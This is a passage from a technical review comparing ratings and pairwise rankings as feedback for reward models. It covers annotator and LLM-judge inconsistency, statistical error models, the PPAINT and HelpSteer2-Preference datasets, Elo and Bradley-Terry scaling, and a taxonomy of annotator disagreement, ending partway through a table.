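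Ties in the model's rankings have a different origin. The prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to print either "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no option for a tie. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie only when the model's choice changed after they swapped the order of the responses, so the 47.1% of pairs labelled "equal" are all pairs on which the model was inconsistent within the ranking format. A model that chose at random on every query would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, and so would one that always picked the first response on half the pairs and judged the other half perfectly. An "equal" label could therefore mean either that the responses were evenly matched or that the model favoured one position.

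Human rankers could mark a tie, but the button was labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Raters saw no such warning, and because they judged one response at a time, they could not have known that they were creating a tie. This may be why human annotators produced ties on 40.8% of pairs when rating and 30.9% when ranking.

### Whether annotators changed their criteria

Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to annotators weighing different qualities when rating than when ranking. This is plausible. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's preferences between bets could reverse when they priced the bets instead of choosing between them, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites this as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. But the design of the study by Bansal and colleagues makes such a change in criteria hard to detect.

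The people differed along with the format. According to the appendix, 26 workers took part, 13 for ratings and 13 for rankings. A conflict between the formats is therefore also a conflict between two groups of people, who might have disagreed even if everyone had given rankings. Some later work overlooks this. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, for example, describe the disagreement as occurring "even when collected from the same annotators". (Their own study did use the same experts for both formats.)

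Human annotators who ranked responses disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with different annotators who rated them. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between human rankers, with half credit when only one of the two verdicts is a tie. Applying the same rule to the comparison between human ratings and rankings gives 63.1%, which is the 40.6% of verdicts that were identical plus half of the 45.0% with a tie on one side.

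The two figures aren't quite comparable, though. The 62.7% compares one person with a merged label, while the 63.1% compares two merged labels, and merging three answers removes some of the error. Two separate majorities of rankers would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the choice between rating and ranking may still explain some of the disagreement.

A better baseline would have the same people answer twice in the same format, which the study did not do. The researchers did recalculate the rate using four different selections of three annotators from the same four people, and the standard deviation was only 1.6 points. But any two of those selections share at least two annotators, and the overall rate can hold steady while the labels on individual pairs change. Labels could also have changed unnoticed in their test with GPT-3.5-Turbo at three settings of randomness, where the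 standard deviation was 2.7 points.

Later studies suggest how large such a baseline might be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how assistants use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, with a margin of about 11 points either way because the sample is small. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called the response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The 68.0% is not directly comparable with the 65.8% for pairs with a preference in both formats, which leaves out ties. Leaving out repeats that ended in "about the same" could only raise the 68.0%. Even so, people evidently reverse or drop many of their own preferences when the format stays the same.

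Ratings from models also vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each judge score every response ten times, with some randomness in the output. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, so the order of two responses whose scores differ by one point can easily change when they are scored again.

Bansal and colleagues tried an intermediate format, in which annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. These scores ordered the responses differently from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate of disagreement as between ratings and rankings. Both sets of answers were ratings, so the type of answer can't explain the disagreement. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to other qualities when they see two responses together, as Hsee's work on joint and separate evaluation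 would predict. But a second round of separate ratings might have disagreed with the first just as often, so without one we can't tell how much of the 58% comes from seeing the responses together.

### What independent errors alone would produce

A simple model, based on Shah and colleagues' formulas for rating and comparison errors, shows how much disagreement can arise when everyone applies the same criteria. Suppose response B is better than response A by $\Delta = 0.5$ points on the seven-point scale. Errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_c = 1$ for each rating and $\sigma = 0.7$ for a direct comparison. For now, the model excludes ties.

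An order derived from ratings contains two rating errors, so the chances that each format gets the order right are

$$p_{\text{rating}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c}\right) = 0.64, \qquad p_{\text{ranking}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) = 0.76$$

The formats agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p_{\text{rating}}\,p_{\text{ranking}} + (1 - p_{\text{rating}})(1 - p_{\text{ranking}}) \approx 0.57$$

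Ratings and rankings therefore conflict on 43% of pairs even when the criteria stay the same. Under the same assumptions, two rounds of ratings would agree on 54% of pairs and two rounds of rankings on 64%. Agreement between a rating and a ranking falls between these, at 57%, so a test for an effect of format needs both repeated ratings and repeated rankings. This 57% also depends heavily on the true gap between the two responses, rising to 72% if the gap is one point and 92% if it is two.

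Ties lower format consistency further. If annotators round their ratings to whole numbers, true scores are spread evenly between those numbers, and rankers say "equal" whenever they perceive a gap below 0.35 points, then 26% of pairs tie in the ratings and 30% in the rankings. Format consistency then falls to 40%, almost exactly the human result.

The match is partly luck, because these numbers are illustrative rather than fitted to the data. The model produces too few tied ratings (26%, against 41% in the data) and too many opposite preferences (20% against 14%). Still, a rating error of about 1 is realistic. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one person's rating differed from the average of three others by a mean of 1.08 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 if the errors are normal and independent. Merging three annotators' answers reduces the errors, but the percentages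 before rounding stay the same if the true gaps are smaller in the same proportion. A consistency of 40% is therefore possible without any shift in what annotators value.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors would be of a different kind, because Bansal and colleagues ran it at the setting with the least randomness, where the same query should mostly return the same answer. The errors would come from details of the query, such as the order of the responses, so repeating the query wouldn't reveal them.

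### Explanations and score gaps

The direct evidence for a change of criteria comes from a smaller exercise with 50 pairs, in which annotators also wrote down their reasons. Three people judged each item in each format, and raters and rankers were again different people. Bansal and colleagues conclude in their abstract, based on the annotators' comments, that humans rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare responses.

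Two of the three conflicts that the paper prints point the other way, with rankers favouring the denser response and raters penalising its faults. In one, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question with a long list of rules, and neither response followed them properly. Two of the three rankers chose the longer response, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring". The raters gave the longer response a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mainly because the longer one broke more of the rules. In the other, about the video game series Age of Empires, all three rankers preferred the more detailed response, while raters marked it down for copying the source text and stopping abruptly.

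The remaining example fits the abstract better. The task was to ask how often an event happens. Raters slightly favoured the response with more historical detail, while one ranker objected that it gave away part of the answer. However, the raters' averages were 6.00 and 6.67, which rounded to 6 and 7, and the rankers split two to one. If one rater had scored the more detailed response one point lower, the rounded averages would have tied.

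In their explanations, rankers mostly wrote about differences between the responses, while raters listed what was good or bad about a single response. This may mean that the two groups judge differently, or only that each group answered the question it was asked.

If raters valued density more than rankers did, their scores should also rise with how much a response contains. Bansal and colleagues checked length and the number of different words, and found no clear relation in either format. Responses that human raters scored 3 averaged 49.7 words, and those scored 7 averaged 48.3. In the human rankings, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Neither measure is the same as density, but these results give little support to the idea that raters valued it more.

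Score gaps provide firmer evidence, though not about criteria. When the human ratings and rankings agreed on the better response, its rating was 1.58 points higher on average. The average gap was 1.28 when they disagreed on which response was better and 1.29 when only the rankings tied. The corresponding gaps for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 1.22, 1.12 and 1.12. Its ratings are whole numbers, so two different ratings are at least one point apart, and an average of 1.12 means that at least 88% of those conflicts had a gap of exactly one point. The four human rankers also agreed with each other more on pairs where the ratings and rankings were consistent.

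Bansal and colleagues infer that inconsistent pairs are closer in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that when language models act as judges, the size of the gap between two responses affects both how often their judgments are inconsistent and how often they differ from people's. Independent errors in ratings and rankings would produce disagreements mainly on close pairs. So would annotators using different criteria for rating and ranking, since a response that is better in every respect wins under any criteria.

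To distinguish random error from a change of criteria, researchers would need to know which response is better on which quality. Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out random error because they knew which bet was safe and which was risky, and the conflicts ran overwhelmingly in one direction. In the tables above, "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so no such direction can appear. If the responses were instead labeled "more accurate" and "more detailed", and conflicts ran much more often in one direction than the other, that would be good evidence of a change of criteria.

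### Testing a model in the format used to train it

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked one. Annotators compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which annotators preferred the reward model's pick, counting a tie as half a win.

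When humans ranked the responses, Alpaca-7B without selection won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the rating-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the ranking-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When humans rated each response separately, the gains were 5 points for the rating-trained model and 4.3 for the ranking-trained one. The ranking-trained model was therefore clearly ahead when humans ranked responses but slightly behind when they rated them, which the paper calls evaluation inconsistency.

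The human results are less certain than they look. Treating each of the 553 instructions as an independent win or loss gives each win rate a margin of error of about 4 points either way. By the same rough calculation, the ranking-trained model's 5.9-point lead under human rankings is about as large as its margin of error of 5.8 points, and the 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance. Ratings also tie often, and counting each tie as half a win pushes win rates towards 50%. The ranking-trained model might therefore be better, with ratings too coarse to show it.

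Evaluations by GPT-3.5-Turbo show a clearer crossover. In the appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-Large as the reward model instead. They then converted the ratings into rankings before training, so that both reward models used the same loss function. They also trained Alpaca-7B on the responses that each original reward model selected, which avoids choosing among 64 responses at the end.

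| Win rates with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Ranking evaluation, trained on ratings | Ranking evaluation, trained on rankings | Rating evaluation, trained on ratings | Rating evaluation, trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large reward models | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| The same, ratings converted to rankings | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Alpaca-7B trained on selected responses | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

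In every row, the model trained in a given format does better when the judge uses that format. The differences in the last row are small. The first two rows use the same ranking-trained model, so the three rows are not independent confirmations. The second row shows that the choice of loss function doesn't cause the pattern.

This pattern is better evidence than the 60% figure that the two formats differ systematically. If ratings and rankings measured the same quality with independent errors, one reward model might be better than the other, but it should be better under both kinds of evaluation. Each model can do better under its own format only if the training and test labels in that format share something that the other format's labels lack.

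For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the disagreement between ratings and rankings may come from the prompts. The rating prompt included an instruction to think step by step before scoring, while the ranking prompt called for the "preferred (least wrong)" output and allowed no text other than the choice. The model also supplied both the training labels and the evaluations, so any tendency that a prompt encouraged would affect both. It is uncertain whether people have similar tendencies, because the human results show a crossover only within the margin of error.

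Testing a model in the feedback format used to train it can make it look better than testing it in the other format would. A developer who trains on rankings and reports only win rates from side-by-side comparisons can't tell how much of the gain would remain if users saw one response at a time.

### Later models as judges

GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and stronger judges may be more consistent. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed on 50% of pairs, compared with 54–58% for versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a stated error of about 4 points. They did not split the figure into ties and opposite preferences, so the improvement could come from fewer of either.

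In the nearest replication, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the same definition of inconsistency, including ties, to 10,800 pairs. On a 1 to 5 scale, ratings disagreed with rankings on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 24.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 28.0% for GPT-4o. The rate was 58.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's disagreement rate thus fell from 58% in the earlier study to 24% in the later one, even though the later study used a coarser rating scale. The model versions and prompts may have differed, and the response pairs certainly did. The earlier study compared answers that a single small model had written to the same instruction, whereas the later one took responses from many different models and balanced them so that every score level was equally common. Conflicts are rare when the responses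 differ widely in quality, as expected from the illustration with independent errors. The disagreement rate therefore depends on the responses being compared as well as on the judge and the format.

Finer ratings also reduce conflict. When Wang, Song and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Rounding therefore caused some of the original conflict, but most of it remained.

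*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different values on a 100-point scale, which makes ties more likely. The study compared GPT-5's separate scores with its direct choices on 7,000 pairs. On 3,662 of them, the scores tied although the study's reference standard favoured one response. When asked to compare these pairs directly, with a tie allowed, GPT-5 made a choice 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its verdicts were correct. By the definition in *Peering Through Preferences*, these ties alone would make at least 51% of the 7,000 pairs inconsistent. The researchers chose the pairs by strata, so the figure doesn't show how common such ties are in ordinary data. It does show that a judge can compare responses well and still have a very high inconsistency rate, because the definition counts a tie in the scores as inconsistent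 with a direct choice even though the tie doesn't favour the other response.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave paired responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. Both models still picked winners when asked to compare the responses, but on questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner often changed between repeated runs. A choice between two responses with the same score may therefore reflect a difference that the scale was too coarse to record, as it usually did for GPT-5, or it may be close to a guess. Repeating the comparison several times would help to tell which.

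## Both formats from the same annotators, and ways to combine them

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, different people did the rating and the ranking. When the same annotators judge the same items in both formats, differences in taste or knowledge between groups cannot explain a conflict between the formats. Ordinary mistakes can still explain it unless annotators also repeat some judgements. Other things that change with the format can also explain it, such as which task comes first or how many judgements each item receives.

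### Two formats on one screen

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the same three to five people rate both responses to a prompt on helpfulness and other qualities, then give a graded preference. The researchers removed tasks where the preferences varied widely. In about 27% of the remaining tasks, the two responses had equal helpfulness scores. Annotators still favoured one response overall in 45.5% of these ties, or about 12% of the remaining tasks. In another 7.4%, the scores differed but the preferences averaged to zero.

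Pairs with a tie in only one format therefore make up about 20% of the data, compared with 45% in the human data of Bansal and colleagues. Format consistency can therefore be at most about 80%, whereas Bansal and colleagues found 40.6%. It is probably not much lower than 80%, because the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness, so few pairs are likely to have opposite preferences in the two formats.

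Using the same annotators is only one possible reason for the improvement. The annotators had just rated the two responses when they chose between them, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. They also saw both responses while rating, and the filtering removed the most disputed tasks. Independent ratings and rankings from the same people would probably agree less than 80% of the time.

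### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

PPAINT, a dataset by Zhao and colleagues, collected ratings and comparisons from the same experts in separate phases. It covers 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories, with five experts per category. The experts first rated each painting on its own from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared pairs, with ties allowed. In both phases they judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality separately. Before and during the rating phase, they could look at reference paintings that illustrated the five score levels. Each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in a category, and the full dataset contains 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

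Zhao and colleagues then measured how well the experts agreed with each other within each format. Their main measure is Kendall's W, which takes a full order of the $n$ paintings from each of $m$ experts and adds up the ranks that each painting received:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared differences between the paintings' rank totals and the average total. If all experts give the same order, the totals are as spread out as possible and $W$ is 1. Five unrelated orders give a $W$ of about 0.2. The formula $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$ converts $W$ into the average rank correlation between two experts, which is about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

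| Average over 15 combinations of category and quality | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the orders from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Share of triplets (one good, one medium, one poor painting) in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs on which one expert's order matches the panel's | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations. The four measures are not independent evidence of this, because they all start from the same experts' orders. None of them counts how often an expert's ratings contradict that expert's own comparisons.

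### How much of the advantage comes from more judgements

When an expert's ratings are used to order the paintings, each painting's place depends on a single rating. In the comparison phase, each painting appeared in about 24 of the expert's pairs. Zhao and colleagues combined the results with Elo, a chess rating system in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, so a slip on one pair has little effect on the final order. Slips were common enough to matter, since experts who saw the same pair again made the same choice only 78% to 93% of the time.

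A rough calculation suggests that the number of judgements could account for the whole difference in W. Suppose that 24 comparisons per painting remove nearly all of an expert's random error, so that 0.74 is the true correlation between two experts' tastes. Random error in single ratings would lower this correlation to 0.62 if an expert who rated the same paintings twice produced orders that correlated at about 0.84 (0.62/0.74), which would be quite good for a scale with only five values.

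Zhao and colleagues conclude from two controls that the advantage of comparisons comes from the format itself. In one, they used each expert's ratings to derive verdicts on the same 612 pairs. This equalises the number of labels but not the number of judgements, because the 612 verdicts come from only 50 ratings. It also removes Elo's averaging, because each direct comparison is set against the difference between two single ratings. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from their ratings. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons therefore keep some advantage at the level of single judgements.

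Part of what remains comes from the coarse scale. If an expert spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores, 18% of the pairs tie. The experts also used the scale very differently. The share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across experts, so their ties fell on different pairs. On Kendall's tau, the average agreement between two experts was 0.552 for comparisons and 0.532 for ratings, a much smaller gap than on the other measures. The common version of tau adjusts for ties. If Zhao and colleagues used that version, much of the apparent unreliability of ratings comes from having too few scores to choose from.

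The other control reduces the number of experts. The order from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the order from the full panel's comparisons. For ratings, the correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. Each expert in the comparison phase still made about 24 comparisons per painting, so this control doesn't equalise the number of judgements either. The rating phase took about 7 expert-hours and the comparison phase about 108, so one expert's comparisons took roughly seven hours and three experts' ratings less than an hour and a half. The correlations are only loosely comparable because they refer to different panels, but they give no reason to think that comparisons were the better use of an expert's time.

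A fair test would keep only 50 randomly chosen comparisons per expert and quality, to match the 50 ratings, and recalculate W. Another would use the 108 hours to collect ratings from many more experts. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the individual judgements, so others could run the first test. Neither test would remove the effect of the fixed task order. All the experts rated every painting before comparing any, and Zhao and colleagues concede that familiarity may have helped.

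### A small study of captions

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same people also used both formats, though on different items. Eight participants rated how well ten captions fitted their images, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also chose between two captioned images ten times, and between two captions for the same image ten times. To make the ratings comparable with the choices, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices and left out the ties.

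| | Agreement between two participants | Kappa | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, converted into choices | 85% | 0.69 | 10.16 |
| Choices between captioned images | 95% | 0.85 | 9.45 |
| Choices between captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 9.52 |

The 95% agreement is high largely because the questions were easy. In the source dataset's earlier ratings, the two captioned images in each question differed by 2.57 points on average. Seven of the eight participants gave identical answers to all ten questions, and the eighth differed on two.

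The choices between captions for one image are a better test. The captions in those choices had an average gap of 1.16 points, compared with 1.39 for all 45 possible pairs of the ten rated captions, so the rated pairs were no harder on average. But eight of the rated pairs were closer than the closest pair in the choice task, and with ten questions per task, a few close pairs could produce a difference of this size.

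The times are even less conclusive. Only five participants were faster at choosing between captioned images than at rating, and only four were faster at choosing between captions for one image. Minni and colleagues argue that the result still favours comparison because participants had to read twice as much in the same time. This may mean that choosing takes less thought once people have read the material, but a developer also pays for the time they spend reading.

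The study also trained one model on ratings and another on an equal number of comparisons. The two models ordered new captions almost equally well (0.811 against 0.800 on Kendall's tau). The researchers derived the comparisons from averaged ratings, so the result shows that a model can learn an order without seeing the scores, but leaves open whether people's own choices would make better training data.

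### Agreement and correctness

High agreement can come from a shared mistake. If most annotators favour longer answers, comparing answers side by side may raise agreement but lower accuracy, because it makes differences in length obvious. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of AI judges by Tripathi and co-authors (2025) to caution that every format introduces its own biases. Zhao and colleagues' triplet measure comes closest to a test of correctness, but it also relies on experts' judgement of which paintings were good, medium or poor.

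Agreement between the two formats does not prove that the labels are correct. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whichever response they read last. If reading order caused the difference, it affected both formats, so comparing them would not reveal the bias.

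Researchers need items with a known answer to measure correctness. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 conversations in which an assistant should or should not use something the user said earlier. Each conversation has a good response and a response with one deliberate error, such as following a request the user had since withdrawn. Five language models judged the responses. When they scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, the good response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. When they saw both responses together, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time.

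Most of this difference comes from ties. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise the scores' accuracy to 81%. When the scores differed, the good response had the higher one 98% of the time. The judges made a choice for every pair, but 11% of those choices were wrong. Showing each pair in both orders helps to identify unreliable choices. The judges picked the same response both times in 90.5% of pairs, which implies that they were right both times in about 84% of all pairs and wrong both times in about 6%. Keeping only the consistent choices would give a developer labels for 90.5% of the pairs, with 7% of the labels wrong, while separate scores would give labels for 64% of the pairs, with less than 2% wrong.

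Liu and colleagues warn against taking the 89.0% as evidence that a model can judge whether a single response is acceptable, which is harder than choosing the better of two. When two responses differ only in one deliberate error, comparing them helps the judge find it. In the main task, a judge saw one response and had to say whether it used the conversation properly. The judge that caught the most errors in the published results caught 66.5% of them, and it also objected to 24.6% of the good responses.

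### Putting comparisons on a rating scale

Comparisons don't determine absolute scores, so Zhao and colleagues use them only to rank the items, and they set the scale with a few ratings on which the experts agreed.

They begin by choosing these reference paintings, called anchors. For each category and quality, they look for paintings with scores of 2, 3 and 4 and take up to two at each level, choosing those with the smallest spread between experts. This gives three to six anchors out of 50 paintings. Every painting then starts with the same number of Elo points, and the method goes through the comparisons one by one. If painting $i$ has $q_i$ points and painting $j$ has $q_j$, the expected result for $i$ and the update are

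$$E_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\tau}\right), \qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + K\,(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $\tau$ sets how many points make a large lead. With $K = 32$, a win between two equal paintings moves the winner up by 16 points and the loser down by 16. A win that everyone expected moves them much less. For pairs with an anchor, $K$ is only 6.

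After each pass through the comparisons, the method moves every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target that matches its rating, with 400 points between one score level and the next. After 150 passes, a curve converts the points into scores between 1 and 5:

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a\,q_i + b)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to all the anchors together. If the fit were perfect, a painting 400 points above the level of a 3 would get a 4, one 800 points above would get 4.6, and one 1,200 points above would get 4.86. The curve always rises with $q$, so the paintings stay in the same order. No anchor has a score of 1 or 5, so the shape of the curve determines how quickly scores approach the ends of the scale.

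As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a version of Bradley-Terry that Davidson published in 1970. It gives ties their own probability,

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}{e^{q_i} + e^{q_j} + \nu\, e^{(q_i+q_j)/2}}$$

with a parameter $\nu$ for how readily annotators call a tie. If $\nu = 1$, two equally good paintings tie a third of the time, and a lead of 2 lowers this to 24%. Ties therefore stay in the data, as evidence that two items are close.

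| Elo compared with Davidson's formula | Rank correlation | Average difference in score | Groups with similar score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With anchors | 0.995 | 0.157 | 15 of 15 |
| Without anchors | 0.999 | 0.282 | 8 of 15 |

Without the anchors, the comparisons produced almost the same order, but the level and spread of the scores changed. Anchored and unanchored Elo scores, for example, differed by 0.343 points on average. The close match between the two anchored methods is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both used the same comparisons and anchors. If five experts happened to agree on a misleading rating, both sets of scores would reflect it.

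A related technique turns a model's comparisons into training scores without human labels. Zhao and colleagues had a small image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compare 50 paintings with each other and then place every other painting by comparing it with ten of these. They then trained the same model to predict the resulting scores directly. This raised its correlation with the experts' average ratings from 0.461 to 0.621. Training on the majority outcomes of repeated comparisons raised it to 0.534, and training on the model's own ratings raised it to 0.482. Training on the converted scores also moved the model's average score from 4.48 to 2.84, much closer to the human average of 3.06. Part of that improvement came from the conversion itself, which spreads scores over most of the scale and gives a painting in the middle of the range a 3.

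Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the technique on text in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. They had several models compare requests to an AI assistant by how harmful a given person would find them, and used Elo to turn the models' majority votes into a scale. A model trained on the resulting Elo scale predicted people's own harm ratings with an average error of 0.166 on a 0-to-1 scale. The same base model had an average error of 0.203 when it was only shown a few examples, but one much larger model reached 0.168 that way.

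### Combining the formats in a reward model

Wang and colleagues combined ratings and preferences for text by training on one and then the other. They first compared the two separately, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base and the same prompts and responses. A regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising squared error. The Bradley-Terry models learned from preferences, in three versions. The regular version ignores how strong a preference is. The other two use its strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

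$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher and annotators called it much better. The regular loss is 0.13. The margin loss is 1.31, because the model's lead is below the 3-point margin. The scaled loss is 0.38, the same as if the pair had appeared three times in the data. Scaling gives more weight to strong preferences without requiring a particular gap in scores. But it also triples the weight of a wrong label marked "much better", so it works best if annotators make fewer mistakes when their preferences are strong.

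The finished models' scores on RewardBench were:

| Starting point | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 on its own, against 92.7 for the best separate Bradley-Terry model. This difference is negligible, because with 2,985 tasks each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points. Starting from the regression model improved all three versions of the Bradley-Terry model by 1.0 to 1.5 points, which is more convincing than any single difference. ExPO, a further step that pushes the model's weights beyond where training ended, raised the best result to 94.1.

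The gain may come from a better starting point rather than from information that only ratings contain. Wang and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry model built directly on Llama starts with a high loss, and that starting from a model that already predicts helpfulness avoids this. Training on preferences in both stages would show whether a better starting point is enough. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that preferences derived from ratings worked comparatively poorly as training data for Bradley-Terry models, which suggests that directly stated preferences add something beyond the ratings.

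Here the ratings are a starting point, whereas in PPAINT they set the final scale. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so after the second stage a score of 3 may no longer match what annotators described as a 3. RewardBench can't detect this shift because it only tests the order of two responses. A developer who wants to reject all answers below a certain quality would need to check the scores against ratings again.

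### From paintings and captions to written answers

Zhao and colleagues tested matched ratings and comparisons only on Chinese paintings. Their finding that comparisons separate items with the same rating is the most likely to carry over to text, because it also appears in HelpSteer2-Preference and PersEvalBench. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Annotators can take in a painting at a glance, but to compare two long answers they must read both and remember the first. They may also have to look up facts to find errors in written answers, whichever format they use.

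PPAINT's method of combining the formats also depends on dense comparisons. Within each category, any two paintings were compared either directly or with the same third painting. A typical preference dataset has no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so Elo could not rank all its responses together, and each prompt would need its own anchors.

Annotators could instead compare answers to different prompts, as Minni and colleagues' participants compared captions for different images. This is most natural when the same question applies to every item, such as how harmful a request is. To compare general quality, an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. Rating each answer separately avoids that question, and a few ratings from annotators who agree may be enough to link the prompts.

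## Error, real disagreement and absent preferences

An annotator who contradicts the majority may have made a mistake, but may also have an unusual taste, have understood the question differently, or have had no preference and clicked a button because the task required it. Preference datasets record all of these identically. If developers treat every minority label as noise, they throw out real preferences along with the mistakes, but if they treat every label as a preference, they train partly on answers that don't reflect one.

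### One label, several explanations

A pair from Anthropic's public HH dataset shows the difficulty. Yeh, Wang and colleagues present it as a clear human mistake in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024). A user discussing date ideas writes that board games are a great one and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In one response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to create a custom one. In the other, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike or cooking together. The original annotator chose the first response.

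A wrong click or a hasty reading would explain this choice. But the annotator may have liked the first response's enthusiasm, which is a matter of taste. They may have taken "others" to mean other board games, or "helpful" to mean staying on the user's topic. Or they may have cared about neither response. Yeh and colleagues' main text retells the example with the user asking for "other activities", which removes the ambiguity of "others" and makes the label look more clearly wrong than it is.

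Extra data would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Same pair again, weeks later | Question reworded | Responses in reverse order | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Choice usually changes | Choice usually changes | Choice usually changes | Fits the other response better |
| Taste | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Names a quality that others value less |
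| Different reading | Same choice | Choice changes if the new wording rules out that reading | Same choice | Shows what the annotator took the question to mean |
| No preference | Choice changes about half the time | Choice changes about half the time | Choice may follow the position on the screen | Vague, or about a trivial detail |

Showing the same annotator a pair again separates stable causes of disagreement (taste and different readings) from unstable ones (slips and absent preferences). It cannot expose a stable but false belief. An annotator who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose the Zuma answer every time, and only a written reason or a reference answer will reveal the error. Telling a slip from an absent preference requires repeating many pairs, because a careful person slips only occasionally, while someone with no views on a subject is inconsistent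 on most pairs about it. Written reasons help with the other distinctions, though people can make up a reason after choosing.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues introduced a taxonomy of ten causes of disagreement. They used the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 and the comparisons in MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair. They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

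| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, describing one or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
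| Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
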